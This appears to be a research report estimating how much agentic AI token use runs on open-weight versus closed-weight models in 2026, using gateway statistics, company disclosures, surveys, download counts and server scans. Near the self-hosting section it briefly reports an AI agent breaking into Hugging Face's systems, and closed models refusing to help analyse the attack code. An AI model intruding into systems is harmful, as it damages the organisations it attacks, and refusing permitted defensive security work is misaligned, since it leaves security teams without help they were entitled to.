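Both of Vercel's summer reports give 11% for April, but Kitson's article gives 13%. The most likely reason is a change of method. In July, Vercel warned that it might revise earlier months "as data completes". A month later the note read "as methodology is updated", and the next report gave the higher figure. Late data are a less likely cause, since April was long over and two reports in a row had given 11%. Vercel may have started to count open models that other companies host, which would raise the share, though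 the accounts of its September report don't confirm this.

A wider definition doesn't explain the December figure, which moved in the other direction. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*, another account of the September report, gives 10% for December 2025, while Banyan Hill's later newsletter gives 7% for the end of the year. Vercel may have revised the figure again, or one of the two publications may have misread a chart.

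Comparisons should therefore stay within one edition where possible. The rise from 10% in December to 56% in August comes from a single edition, but a rise from 7% to 56% combines two and may exaggerate the change. The jump from 36% in July to 56% in August also crosses editions. If the new method raised July's figure by as much as April's, July would have been about 38% (adding the same two points) or 43% (raising it in the same proportion). The real increase in August would then be 13 to 18 percentage points instead of 20, which is still very large for one month.

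Open-weight models have a smaller share of spending on Vercel's gateway than of tokens. Vercel's token and spending shares imply that an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one at list prices in both August and September. The rise in open models' spending share from 14% to 23% therefore came from higher volume, not higher relative prices. Kitson notes that Anthropic still received 64% of all spending on the gateway in August.

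OpenRouter's and Vercel's open-model shares differed much more in spring than in autumn. In April, open and unclassified models had 48% of OpenRouter's tokens, while Vercel put open models at 11% or 13%. By September, Vercel's figure was about 71%, and the share in OpenRouter's sample for June to October was 73%. The four-developer rule explains part of the April gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The rest probably comes from differences in the gateways' customers and in what those customers used before they moved.

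### Whose requests reach a gateway

According to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*, developers choose OpenRouter when they want the cheapest useful model from a large menu, and Vercel when they already build on its platform and want one key and one bill. Large companies that want to control which employees can call which models may instead run a gateway such as Kong within their own systems, and neither OpenRouter's nor Vercel's public data includes that traffic. OpenRouter's customers are therefore probably more price-sensitive than AI users in general, which raises the share of cheap open models in its traffic.

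Gateway customers also find it easy to switch models. On Vercel's gateway, it takes one line of code. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Taboga describes how much harder switching is for a company with coding agents built into its release process, connections to outside tools, and prompts tuned to one model's behaviour. It is still possible, and he mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But because gateways over-represent customers who can easily switch to a new release, the share of open models there probably changes earlier and faster than elsewhere.

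A few very large applications can also move the whole series. Google's models processed nearly 40% of Vercel's tokens in April and 11% in July, while DeepSeek's share rose from under 1% to a quarter. Open models' total share rose from 11% to 36% over the same months, so DeepSeek alone accounts for nearly all the increase. Vercel says most of the token share that Google lost went to DeepSeek, mainly in consumer-facing work. In July, Google's share of personal-assistant tokens fell by more than half and DeepSeek's more than tripled. Vercel doesn't say how many applications caused the shift. But on 5 May its leaderboard showed one Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, with 29.8% of all traffic, and a handful of large customers switching from that model would be enough to cause it.

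The open share of tokens can change without much change in capable agent activity, as when customers replace a cheap closed model with a cheaper open one in a chat application. Recalculating the share without the largest open model shows how much one month's figure can depend on one product. DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of Vercel's tokens in July, and without it the open share would have been about 20% instead of 36%. The lower figure isn't a better estimate of the true share, since V4 Flash's traffic is real usage. The same check would be worth repeating for the largest applications if the gateways published their token counts.

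DeepSeek gained in coding as well as chat. In July it had nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel, while Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the spending.

Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 can't explain much of the summer rise in the open share. The company suspended access from 12 June to the end of the month to comply with a US export-control directive, which could have pushed its users towards open models. If so, the open share should have fallen back when access resumed on 1 July, but it rose by seven points.

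Free models may also bias the open share of tokens upward. OpenRouter offers some models at no charge, and free use adds tokens without adding spending. Developers of open models have a strong reason to attract users with free access. Borri and colleagues describe their data as paid consumption. If Taboga's weekly estimates included a lot of free traffic missing from that data, his totals should be noticeably higher than theirs, but they aren't. Either free use is a small part of OpenRouter's traffic or both counts treat it the same way.

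The task labels in the 2025 study have a selection problem too, because OpenRouter classified only requests from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. These users are presumably the most price-sensitive of an already price-sensitive group. The classifier also read only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which an agent program often fills with standing instructions that reveal little about the task. OpenRouter used a different classifier in 2026, so neither fault necessarily affects the later labels, but the change means that the 2025 and 2026 task shares can't be treated as one series.

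The customers missing from gateways probably matter more than any of this. Sacra puts OpenRouter's fee at roughly 5% of token spending. A company that spends $10 million a year on one developer's models would pay about $500,000 for access to other models it doesn't use, so a direct contract would suit it better. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals, law firms and public administrations need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and that most customers buy finished products, such as a chat subscription or a coding agent, instead of raw tokens. Much of these customers' use goes straight to the developer or a licensed cloud.

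Direct sales are likely to favour closed models, whose developers have the large subscription businesses. That would make the closed share of all hosted use higher than its share of gateway traffic. But open-weight developers also sell directly. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity, and OpenRouter's figures don't include Moonshot's subscribers. The size of the correction depends on how much traffic each developer serves outside the gateways, which could be a great deal because OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens.

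### No self-hosted use

All the traffic in this section, on both Vercel's gateway and OpenRouter, is hosted. Agents whose operators run open-weight models on their own machines send nothing through either gateway, so the shares above exclude them.

Vercel's 71% is the share of its customers' tokens that went to hosted open models. The share of work that businesses run in-house could be large or negligible without changing that figure. Banyan Hill's newsletter gives the 71% after explaining that businesses can run open-weight models on their own systems without sending sensitive information to the large developers, so a reader could reasonably mistake it for the share of work that businesses have brought in-house.

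When customers start hosting open models themselves, gateway data can make those models look less popular. Suppose a gateway processes 100 tokens, 70 of them on open models, and customers then move 20 of those 70 to their own machines. The gateway now processes 80 tokens, 50 of them on open models, so the reported open share falls from 70% to 62.5%. Someone reading only the gateway's report could conclude that customers were returning to closed models, although closed models still processed 30 tokens and self-hosted use had risen from zero to 20.

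## Scaling up from gateways to all hosted use

OpenRouter and Vercel publish detailed figures, but most hosted use doesn't pass through either. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the tokens processed worldwide, but they don't show how they got this figure. Their monthly totals for OpenRouter add up to roughly 1.8 quadrillion tokens from January 2025 to September 2026. If that was 2%, the world processed about 90 quadrillion tokens in those 21 months.

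The true share may be smaller. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an article from a research institute that tracks AI trends, cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. OpenRouter processed 156 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2026 and 399 trillion in the second, which are 0.4% and 1.0% of that estimate. Its traffic rose to 1,111 trillion in the third quarter. World use has been growing about tenfold a year, so OpenRouter's share that quarter was probably between 0.9% and 1.6%, depending on which quarter the estimate describes.

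Multiplying OpenRouter's figures by fifty or a hundred would assume that everyone else chooses models the way OpenRouter's customers do. Closed models had only 27% of OpenRouter's tokens over the summer, and the largest AI companies' disclosures make it hard to believe that closed models' worldwide share is that low.

### What the companies disclose

Companies report their token volumes per second, minute, day, month or half-year, and they rarely count the same things. The table converts the figures to trillions of tokens a day.

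| Who | Period | Trillions of tokens a day | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | September 2026 | 18 | Paid requests through the gateway |
| Google, all platforms | Spring 2026 | 104 | Search summaries, consumer products and APIs |
| Google, APIs only | October 2026 | 46 | Google's own models, called from customers' software |
| OpenAI, lower figure | October 2025 | 8.6 | Apparently API use only |
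| OpenAI, higher figure | March 2026 | over 100 | Scope not stated, presumably includes ChatGPT |
| Microsoft | First half of 2025 | about 2.8 | Scope not stated, may include OpenAI models |
| ByteDance | Spring 2026 | 120 | Chat, video generation and business customers |
| China | March 2026 | 140 | The government's national total |
| Meta's employees | One month, by spring 2026 | 2 | Internal use |
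| World (Exponential View) | One quarter, by spring 2026 | 440 | All providers |

Google's figure for all platforms includes the summaries it generates for search results, which involve no agent. Its API figure is more relevant, since companies that build agents on Gemini would mostly use the API. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 28 October that the API processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40% in a quarter, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), gives 14 trillion a day for the last quarter of 2025. Google's APIs therefore probably processed between 14 and 33 trillion tokens a day in spring 2026, which is 13% to 32% of its total.

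The OpenAI figures are even further apart. SUFE gives 8.6 trillion tokens a day for October 2025 and treats it as API use. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that only OpenAI, Google and ByteDance had passed 100 trillion a day by March. LatePost probably counted ChatGPT and SUFE didn't, though OpenAI's volume could also have grown twelvefold in five months.

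Adding the rows together would count some tokens twice. China's total includes most of ByteDance's tokens, since ByteDance's usage is mainly domestic. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its cloud, so the same request might appear in both companies' figures. A request to Gemini through OpenRouter is in OpenRouter's count and presumably in Google's. The rows also have different dates, and at tenfold growth a year, usage roughly triples in six months.

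Tokens aren't a uniform unit across languages and media. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, a Chinese text takes 11% to 64% more tokens than an English one on Claude and GPT models, while Qwen and DeepSeek process Chinese more efficiently. SUFE attributes most of China's total to AI-generated video, which uses very large numbers of tokens but isn't agent activity.

China's total also can't be treated as open-weight use. Fortune (2026), which reports the 140 trillion figure, also reports that Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, where the popular Chinese models are mostly open. But it notes that ByteDance has kept its models largely proprietary. If ByteDance's 120 trillion tokens a day were all domestic, closed models would account for at least 86% of the Chinese total. OpenRouter's data is weak evidence about the Chinese market, because Chinese developers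 make up only a little over 6% of its users, according to a researcher quoted by China Services Info.

Despite their faults, the disclosures suggest that most of the world's hosted tokens came from closed models in the spring, when OpenRouter's were split about evenly between open and closed models. If OpenAI, Google and ByteDance each processed at least 100 trillion tokens a day, together they accounted for more than two-thirds of Exponential View's world total, and all three mainly sell closed models. However, a large part of the world's hosted tokens came from chat, search and video.

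### Agent use that bypasses gateways

Coding-agent subscriptions are the clearest case of agent use that gateways miss. A subscriber to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex pays the model's developer a monthly fee, and the agent calls the developer's service directly. OpenAI is extending this arrangement to other companies' products. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) describes "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets people use their ChatGPT allowance inside apps such as Notion. If an app that bought tokens through a gateway switched to its users' allowances, the gateway's closed share would fall even though the app still ran on OpenAI's models.

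Large companies' direct contracts are probably even bigger. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Meta's figure is about two-thirds of all the tokens OpenRouter processed in April 2026.

Anthropic's models do much of this work, and its revenue can be used to estimate how much. The press has reported customer details from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its public share sale. Most revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, and the rest includes subscriptions such as Pro and Max, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and more than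 1,900 brought in at least $1 million. About 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

Some of those customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that these sales came to roughly $1 billion in 2025, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from serving models. It bases this on a report that Anthropic paid cloud companies $360 million that year as their share of the sales. Epoch assumes the clouds keep 20% to 40% of the revenue, which would put sales anywhere from $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, so its estimate is near the bottom of the range. All of this is hosted closed-weight use.

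Dividing revenue by an assumed price per token gives an estimate of token volume. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to media reports, $16.8 billion in the third. CGTN gives list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, and $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5. With 25 input tokens for each output token, one of Epoch's settings for agents, the average price per million tokens is $5.77 for Opus and $1.15 for Haiku. At those prices, third-quarter revenue would have paid for 32 trillion tokens a day if customers used only Opus, or 158 trillion if they used only Haiku.

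So Anthropic alone probably processed between 2.5 and 13 times as many tokens as all of OpenRouter that quarter. Discounts for cached input lower the real average price, even for customers on expensive models, while Claude Fable 5.1 raises it because its list price is twice that of Opus.

The conversion doesn't show how many of the tokens belonged to agents. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion in a note from the second quarter, about 5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for that quarter. But the figure may be out of date, and customers can run agents on the API without the revenue being counted as Claude Code's. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes roughly 80% of the company's revenue to enterprises and much of its growth to customers deploying more agents that take more steps.

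### What company buyers told surveys

Surveys also cover customers who don't use gateways. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between 30 June and 10 July 2025. They worked at companies building AI applications, either enterprises with at least 5,000 employees or startups that had raised at least $5 million. Respondents reported what share of their AI workloads used each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's application. Open-weight models, which Menlo calls open-source, accounted for 13% of workloads, down from 19% six months earlier.

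The fall from 19% to 13% may be mostly noise. If each of 150 respondents had named one model, the margin of error around 13% would be about five percentage points either way, and weighting usually widens it. More importantly, the 13% covers open models regardless of who ran them. It would include both a company running Llama on its own servers and one buying Llama from an inference host, so the hosted open share was lower by an unknown amount.

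Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, as its report discloses. Its survey ranked Anthropic first among enterprise suppliers, with 32% of usage. Anthropic benefits if people think companies prefer closed models, and OpenRouter benefits when customers want many models. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but a venture firm may find it easiest to survey companies in its own circle, and those may favor Claude more than most companies do.

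Menlo ran a larger survey of 495 decision-makers at US enterprises in November 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the survey put Anthropic's share at 40% of enterprise spending on language models and 54% of the coding category. The 40% doesn't show growth from the earlier survey's 32%, because that survey measured usage and this one measured spending. PitchBook also gives Claude Code 54% of enterprise coding, but this is probably the same number rather than independent confirmation.

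Open models have a 13% share in the surveys and more than 70% on the gateways, mostly because the figures come from different dates. Open models' share on OpenRouter was about 20% between May and September 2025, when Menlo was interviewing, and their share on Vercel was still 7% to 10% that December, so the surveyed companies were roughly in line with the gateways at the time.

Those companies have probably moved more slowly since then, though this is harder to know. Only 11% of Menlo's respondents had switched vendor in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% hadn't switched at all. Teams on Vercel's gateway change their mix of models far more readily. One of Menlo's respondents had tried Llama and DeepSeek but used only closed models in production because the open ones didn't perform as well. Better open models in 2026 may have persuaded that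 company to switch, but it would first have had to test them, approve a supplier and rebuild its prompts.

Menlo estimates the market at $8.4 billion in spending on model APIs, which leaves out ChatGPT, Claude Code and other finished products. A company's workloads on the models it builds with also differ from its employees' use of coding agents. The surveys may therefore miss some of the subscription use that the gateways miss.

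### Chips as an outer limit

Generating tokens requires chips, so the distribution of chips limits how large each kind of use can be. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates who used the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used around 20% to 30% of the operational total. Cloud companies serving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add as much as 5%, and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta about 15%. Together these shares come to 35% to 50%, and Epoch thinks the five developers probably used under half.

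These estimates are tentative. In later documentation, Epoch puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch based that figure on the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The world total of 12 to 16 million is also uncertain, because Epoch knows roughly how many chips had been sold but not how many had been installed.

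The other half includes an unknown amount of inference on open-weight language models, but it also includes other kinds of computing. Meta uses a large part of its chips for recommendation systems, which choose what appears in an Instagram feed. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning computing to its cloud business, where outside customers can use it for anything. Epoch also lists image and audio generation, biology, robotics and smaller language-model developers, some of which keep their weights closed.

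The five developers don't use all their chips to serve customers either. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training. Claude sold through cloud platforms used about 10% of Anthropic's computing and brought in 20% to 25% of its revenue from serving models, which suggests that serving all customers took 40% to 50% of its computing.

A deliberately extreme calculation gives a lower limit on closed models' share. Suppose that half of the five developers' chips served closed models and every other chip in the world served open-weight ones. Closed models would then have had 21% to 33% of the computing power used to serve models. Their true share was well above this, since recommenders and other workloads certainly used many of the chips assigned here to open-weight models. The limit applies to computing power, though, and closed models' share of tokens could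 be lower because a small open model can process many more tokens per chip than a large closed one.

### An estimate for July to September 2026

The estimate below is the closed-weight share of hosted agentic tokens for users outside mainland China. It excludes self-hosted models. It counts closed-weight tokens from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and estimates open-weight tokens by scaling up from OpenRouter.

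| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's average price per million tokens | $5.77 | $1.15 |
| Anthropic's tokens a day | 32 trillion | 158 trillion |
| Growth of OpenAI's API use since October 2025 | fourfold | tenfold |
| OpenAI's API tokens a day | 34 trillion | 86 trillion |
| Google's API tokens a day | 46 trillion | 46 trillion |
| Agentic share at Anthropic and OpenAI | 50% | 73% |
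| Agentic share at Google | 20% | 50% |
| **Closed-weight agentic tokens a day** | **42 trillion** | **201 trillion** |
| OpenRouter's share of hosted open-weight agentic tokens | one-tenth | one-third |
| **Open-weight agentic tokens a day** | **68 trillion** | **20 trillion** |
| **Closed-weight share** | **38%** | **91%** |

Some of these assumptions are based on data. Google reported fourfold growth for its own APIs over the past year, and Epoch puts worldwide growth at tenfold. The 73% is the agentic share on OpenRouter from July to September. The lower shares for Google are guesses based on its small role in coding agents on Vercel's gateway. The estimate for open-weight models starts from OpenRouter's open-weight agentic traffic, which is about 6.8 trillion tokens a day. That is three-quarters of OpenRouter's agentic total, consistent with the task labels.

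OpenRouter's share of hosted open-weight agent use is the weakest assumption. Inference hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks sell directly to customers, as do DeepSeek, Moonshot and the big clouds. In the low case, OpenRouter carries about 3% of the three closed developers' API tokens, so a one-tenth share of open-weight use would mean that users of open models are roughly three times as likely to go through OpenRouter as users of closed ones. A one-third share would make them about ten times as likely, which seems too high for a best guess but is hard to rule out.

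The low case leaves out Codex and ChatGPT subscriptions, and probably OpenAI models sold through Microsoft. It also prices every Anthropic token as if caching earned no discount. The high case depends heavily on Anthropic's low average price. At that price, Anthropic's first-quarter revenue would have paid for 45 trillion tokens a day, which is at least consistent with LatePost's report that only three other companies had passed 100 trillion by March.

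Closed models have 67% of hosted agentic tokens if closed and open use are both at their low estimates, and 75% if both are at their high estimates. Their share falls to 38% only if closed use is near the bottom of its range and open use is near the top. Two-thirds to three-quarters is therefore a reasonable working estimate, with low confidence.

With the low estimate of closed use, closed models would lose their majority if total hosted open-weight agent use were more than 6 times the amount that runs through OpenRouter. With the high estimate, it would have to be more than 30 times that amount. Token counts from a few large inference hosts would settle this much better than data from another gateway.

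The closed share is higher when measured by spending, and the range is narrower. Over the summer, a closed-weight token on OpenRouter cost about eight times as much as an open-weight one. At that ratio, closed models would account for 83% of spending on hosted agents in the low case and 99% in the high case.

Adding mainland China would change the share of agentic tokens that an American identity scheme could cover more than it would change the closed share, because ByteDance's models are closed but an American scheme probably wouldn't include them. If a fifth of China's 140 trillion tokens a day were agentic, that would add 28 trillion a day. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would then have 31% of the world's hosted agentic tokens in the low case and 81% in the high case.

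## Estimating self-hosted use

No gateway or provider records self-hosted use, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from downloads of model files, scans for running servers, surveys, company statements and the models that scientists name in their papers. None of it counts tokens, and most of it mixes self-hosted use with hosted use.

### Downloads

Most developers of open models publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts a download whenever it receives a request for certain "query files", by default a small settings file called config.json. Requests that ask only for information about the file also count, so a program can add to the total without fetching any weights. The public figures also include repeat downloads by the same user.

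Automated systems inflate download counts. If a software team's test downloads a small model each time someone changes the code, and the test runs 50 times a day, it adds 1,500 downloads a month, though the team may never use the model for real work. The counts can also understate use. A company that downloads a large model once and serves its stored copy to 10,000 employees adds only one download. The counts miss use in the same way when cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models.

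The most careful public series of download counts comes from the ATOM Project, which argues for more investment in open models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models, excluding types that can't generate text. They used monthly Hugging Face figures up to July 2025, with abnormal spikes removed, and recorded the totals themselves every day after that. Cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of them and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. The report also gives a total of over 3 billion for the same models and period, perhaps because that figure includes the spikes.

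Most of these downloads are of small models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had about three-quarters of the downloads. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report by Hugging Face, models under 1 billion parameters had 83% of downloads across the whole site, and those above 100 billion had 1%. One tiny model that helps search engines compare texts, and can't run an agent, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

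Even for large models, downloads far exceed the number of machines that could be running them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads by 23 May 2026. If each download ran on its own server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), this model alone would occupy about 94 million GPUs, several times the world's stock of AI chips.

Counts of the same downloads also differ. Alibaba said in August that Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion for the year so far, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also distributes models through its own site, ModelScope, which may explain part of the gap. For 2025, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) give more than 750 million downloads for the small Qwen2.5 models alone. Lambert and Brand's series implies fewer than 800 million downloads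 for all Qwen models from late 2023 to the end of January 2026, most likely because they removed spikes from the data.

Lambert and Brand nevertheless argue that all available usage data correlates strongly with downloads. That holds fairly well for countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones in both downloads and OpenRouter traffic, but much less well for individual developers. Qwen led downloads by a wide margin in January 2026, while DeepSeek led OpenRouter's open-model traffic with 31% of tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27% of that traffic within about a month of its release, without a matching rise in downloads.

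The gap between Qwen's downloads and its hosted traffic could come from people who download small Qwen models and run them at home, or from automated tests, which also favour small models. We can't distinguish the two from the public counts, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of self-hosting.

### Derivative models

A derivative is a model made from another, for example by training it further on new data or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. Hugging Face, which identifies derivatives by a tag that names the parent model, counted 151,448 derived from Qwen by the summer of 2026. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. The analyst firm argues that building on a model shows more commitment than downloading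 it.

That is probably true, but it is weak evidence about who runs the derivatives. Fireworks, an inference host, says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on its customers' own data, so a company can build a derivative and still pay someone else to run it. Most derivatives probably also get little use, since 86% of models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads.

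Compressed copies are a better sign of local use, particularly those in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Community members make nearly all of them. According to The AI Wire, Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF versions of its models. Lambert and Brand exclude GGUF copies from their count of derivatives so that repackaged files don't inflate it. This makes sense for measuring a developer's influence, but it leaves out the copies that home users are most likely to run.

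Coding agents now download models too. Of the agent requests Hugging Face could identify in June 2026, Claude Code made 24% and OpenAI's Codex made 20%. These programs normally run on their developers' closed models, so some requests for open models come from hosted agents. These requests are unlikely to distort download totals much yet, because Hugging Face reports tens of millions of identified agent requests, compared with billions of downloads.

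### Servers in operation

People often serve models with Ollama on personal computers and with vLLM in data centres. Reports from this software could be much better evidence than downloads because they come from machines that are actually running a model. vLLM sends its maintainers anonymous statistics on hardware and configuration unless the operator turns this off. But inference hosts also run vLLM, so a count of installations would mix hosted and self-hosted use. Operators who self-host to protect confidential data are also the most likely to turn reporting off.

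Security researchers instead scan the internet for servers that respond. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys searched for these exposed servers over 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries (The Hacker News, 2026). A little over 30% of the hosts were in China.

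Far fewer than 175,108 hosts were running at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts produced 76% of the observations. The scans averaged about 25,000 observations a day, so they detected at most that many hosts on an average day. Some of the 175,108 may also be the same machine counted again at a new address, since home internet addresses often change.

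Other scans found far fewer. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 exposed servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. TechInformed mentions a 2025 Cisco study that found just over 1,100. The counts differ mainly because the researchers scanned at different times, for different durations and with different methods. For example, over a quarter of the servers in *Ollama Drama* weren't on Ollama's default port, so a scan of only that port would have missed them.

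Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling. This figure is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of hosts that served agents through the standard tool format, because hosts advertise the operations they support, and many popular open models support tool calls whether or not anyone uses them. SentinelLABS's conclusion that the persistent hosts are "configured for action" therefore goes further than the evidence. The study also identified 5,000 highly capable hosts with an average uptime of 87%, which are the most likely to do steady work.

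The scan's main weakness as a measure of self-hosting is that it misses every safely configured server, such as a bank's server running an open model behind a firewall. The exposed hosts also tend to run small models, most often with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the scan does not measure whether these can complete long tasks.

### Surveys and company statements

Surveys can reach companies whose servers are invisible to scans, but the usual questions don't separate self-hosting from other use of open models. A developer survey that asks whether people have run a model locally counts someone who tried Ollama once the same as someone whose agents run on it all day. Surveys of workloads avoid this problem but often leave out where the model ran. For example, Menlo Ventures reported that open models handled 13% of workloads in mid-2025, but not how many of those workloads were self-hosted.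 Since companies can't normally self-host closed models, self-hosting accounted for at most about 13% of workloads among the companies surveyed.

AT&T's statements have the same gap. According to Infostart, a Hungarian news site citing the Financial Times, the company runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year. It also trains open models further on its own data. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so if the 40% refers to tokens, its open models process about 18 billion of them.

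The report doesn't say where those models run. AT&T could get lower costs and custom models from an inference host or its own machines, so its self-hosted use could be anywhere from zero to 18 billion tokens a day.

Infostart also reports that Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built an internal chat tool on open models and never sends customer data to outside closed models. Self-hosting seems likely there, though again the report doesn't confirm it. According to the same report, companies mentioned open models six times as often in earnings calls and investor conferences in August and September as a year earlier. That measures how much executives talk about open models, and their companies may use them much less than the talk suggests.

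Hugging Face is a clearer case of self-hosting. After an AI agent broke into its systems, the company tried to analyse the attack code with closed models, but their safety rules blocked the requests. According to The AI Wire, it finished the work with a compressed version of the open model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. It self-hosted because of these refusals, not because of price, and security teams may be a small but steady group of self-hosters for the same reason.

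### What scientific papers can add

Scientists usually name the models they use, and their papers cover work that gateways and company surveys miss. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for model names. Software then checked whether each name referred to a language model and whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. It also removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. Of about 340,000 papers with a possible model name, 157,446 remained. In tests, the check for whether a model had been used was right about 89% of the time.

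Papers that use only one model family come closest to showing which models researchers pick when free to choose, since papers that compare many models will include open ones anyway. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%.

The worldwide figure is too high for an estimate that excludes China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that authors at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open model in 37.1% of papers in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. With other open models included, the shares are about 52% and 28%. These estimates cover only papers with a known institution, and papers that used Qwen often lack that information, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

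The 28% is an upper limit on self-hosting in those papers, because a scientist can also use Qwen or Llama through a paid service. The papers also don't include token counts, and they appear months after the work. Most of the papers probably don't involve agents.

Still, the same articles could be used to measure self-hosting directly. Scientists who run a model themselves often name the GPUs or the serving software, while those who use a paid service often mention its API. A classifier trained on those passages could sort Dunivin's papers by where the model ran. That would give the self-hosted share for one well-documented group of users, and repeating it each year would show the trend.

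### Are firms adopting open models faster than self-hosting?

Constellation Research hypothesizes that large companies will adopt open models faster than they adopt self-hosting. It reasons that an inference host handles the GPUs, the scaling and most of the operating work, so a company can change models without first learning to run a cluster.

The growth of inference hosts fits this. Constellation reports that Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day and Together AI more than 400 trillion a month, or about 13 trillion a day. Together's reported traffic nine months earlier, 30 billion tokens a month, looks like a units error because it would mean growth of more than 13,000-fold.

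These two figures also affect the previous section's estimate of hosted use. If 73% of the two hosts' tokens were agentic, as on OpenRouter over the summer, they would carry about 39 trillion agentic tokens a day. The high case for closed models included only 20 trillion for all hosted open models outside China. Using 39 trillion instead lowers the closed share in that case from 91% to 84%. The traffic figures come only from the companies' own claims, and some of the traffic may be simple classification with no agent.

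Local use appears to have grown more slowly than OpenRouter's traffic outside the four big closed developers. Taboga's estimates imply that this traffic grew about sixteenfold between January and July 2026, while the number of GGUF repositories on Hugging Face grew about 5.6-fold in seven months. But repository counts don't measure how much people run the models, and a downloaded model can process ten times as many tokens this month as last without changing the download count.

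The hypothesis is hard to test fairly because inference hosts and gateways publish their growth, partly to attract customers, while companies that move work onto their own machines usually don't report it. The published numbers would look much the same even if self-hosting were growing just as fast. Convenience makes the hypothesis more likely than not for companies that use a moderate amount of AI. It is weaker for very heavy users, who can keep their own machines busy, and for companies that self-host because their data must stay on site.

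### Turning servers into tokens

Multiplying the number of servers by their output speed and hours of use gives an estimate that can be compared with hosted traffic. Gateways count both input and output tokens, so the estimate also needs an assumed ratio of input to output tokens. The table gives this estimate for Ollama servers exposed to the internet. The server counts in the low and high cases come from the SentinelLABS study, and the other values are assumptions.

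| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Output tokens per second | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Hours of work a day | 0.5 | 2 | 21 |
| Output tokens a day | 90 million | 3.2 billion | 189 billion |
| Input tokens per output token | 3 | 10 | 25 |
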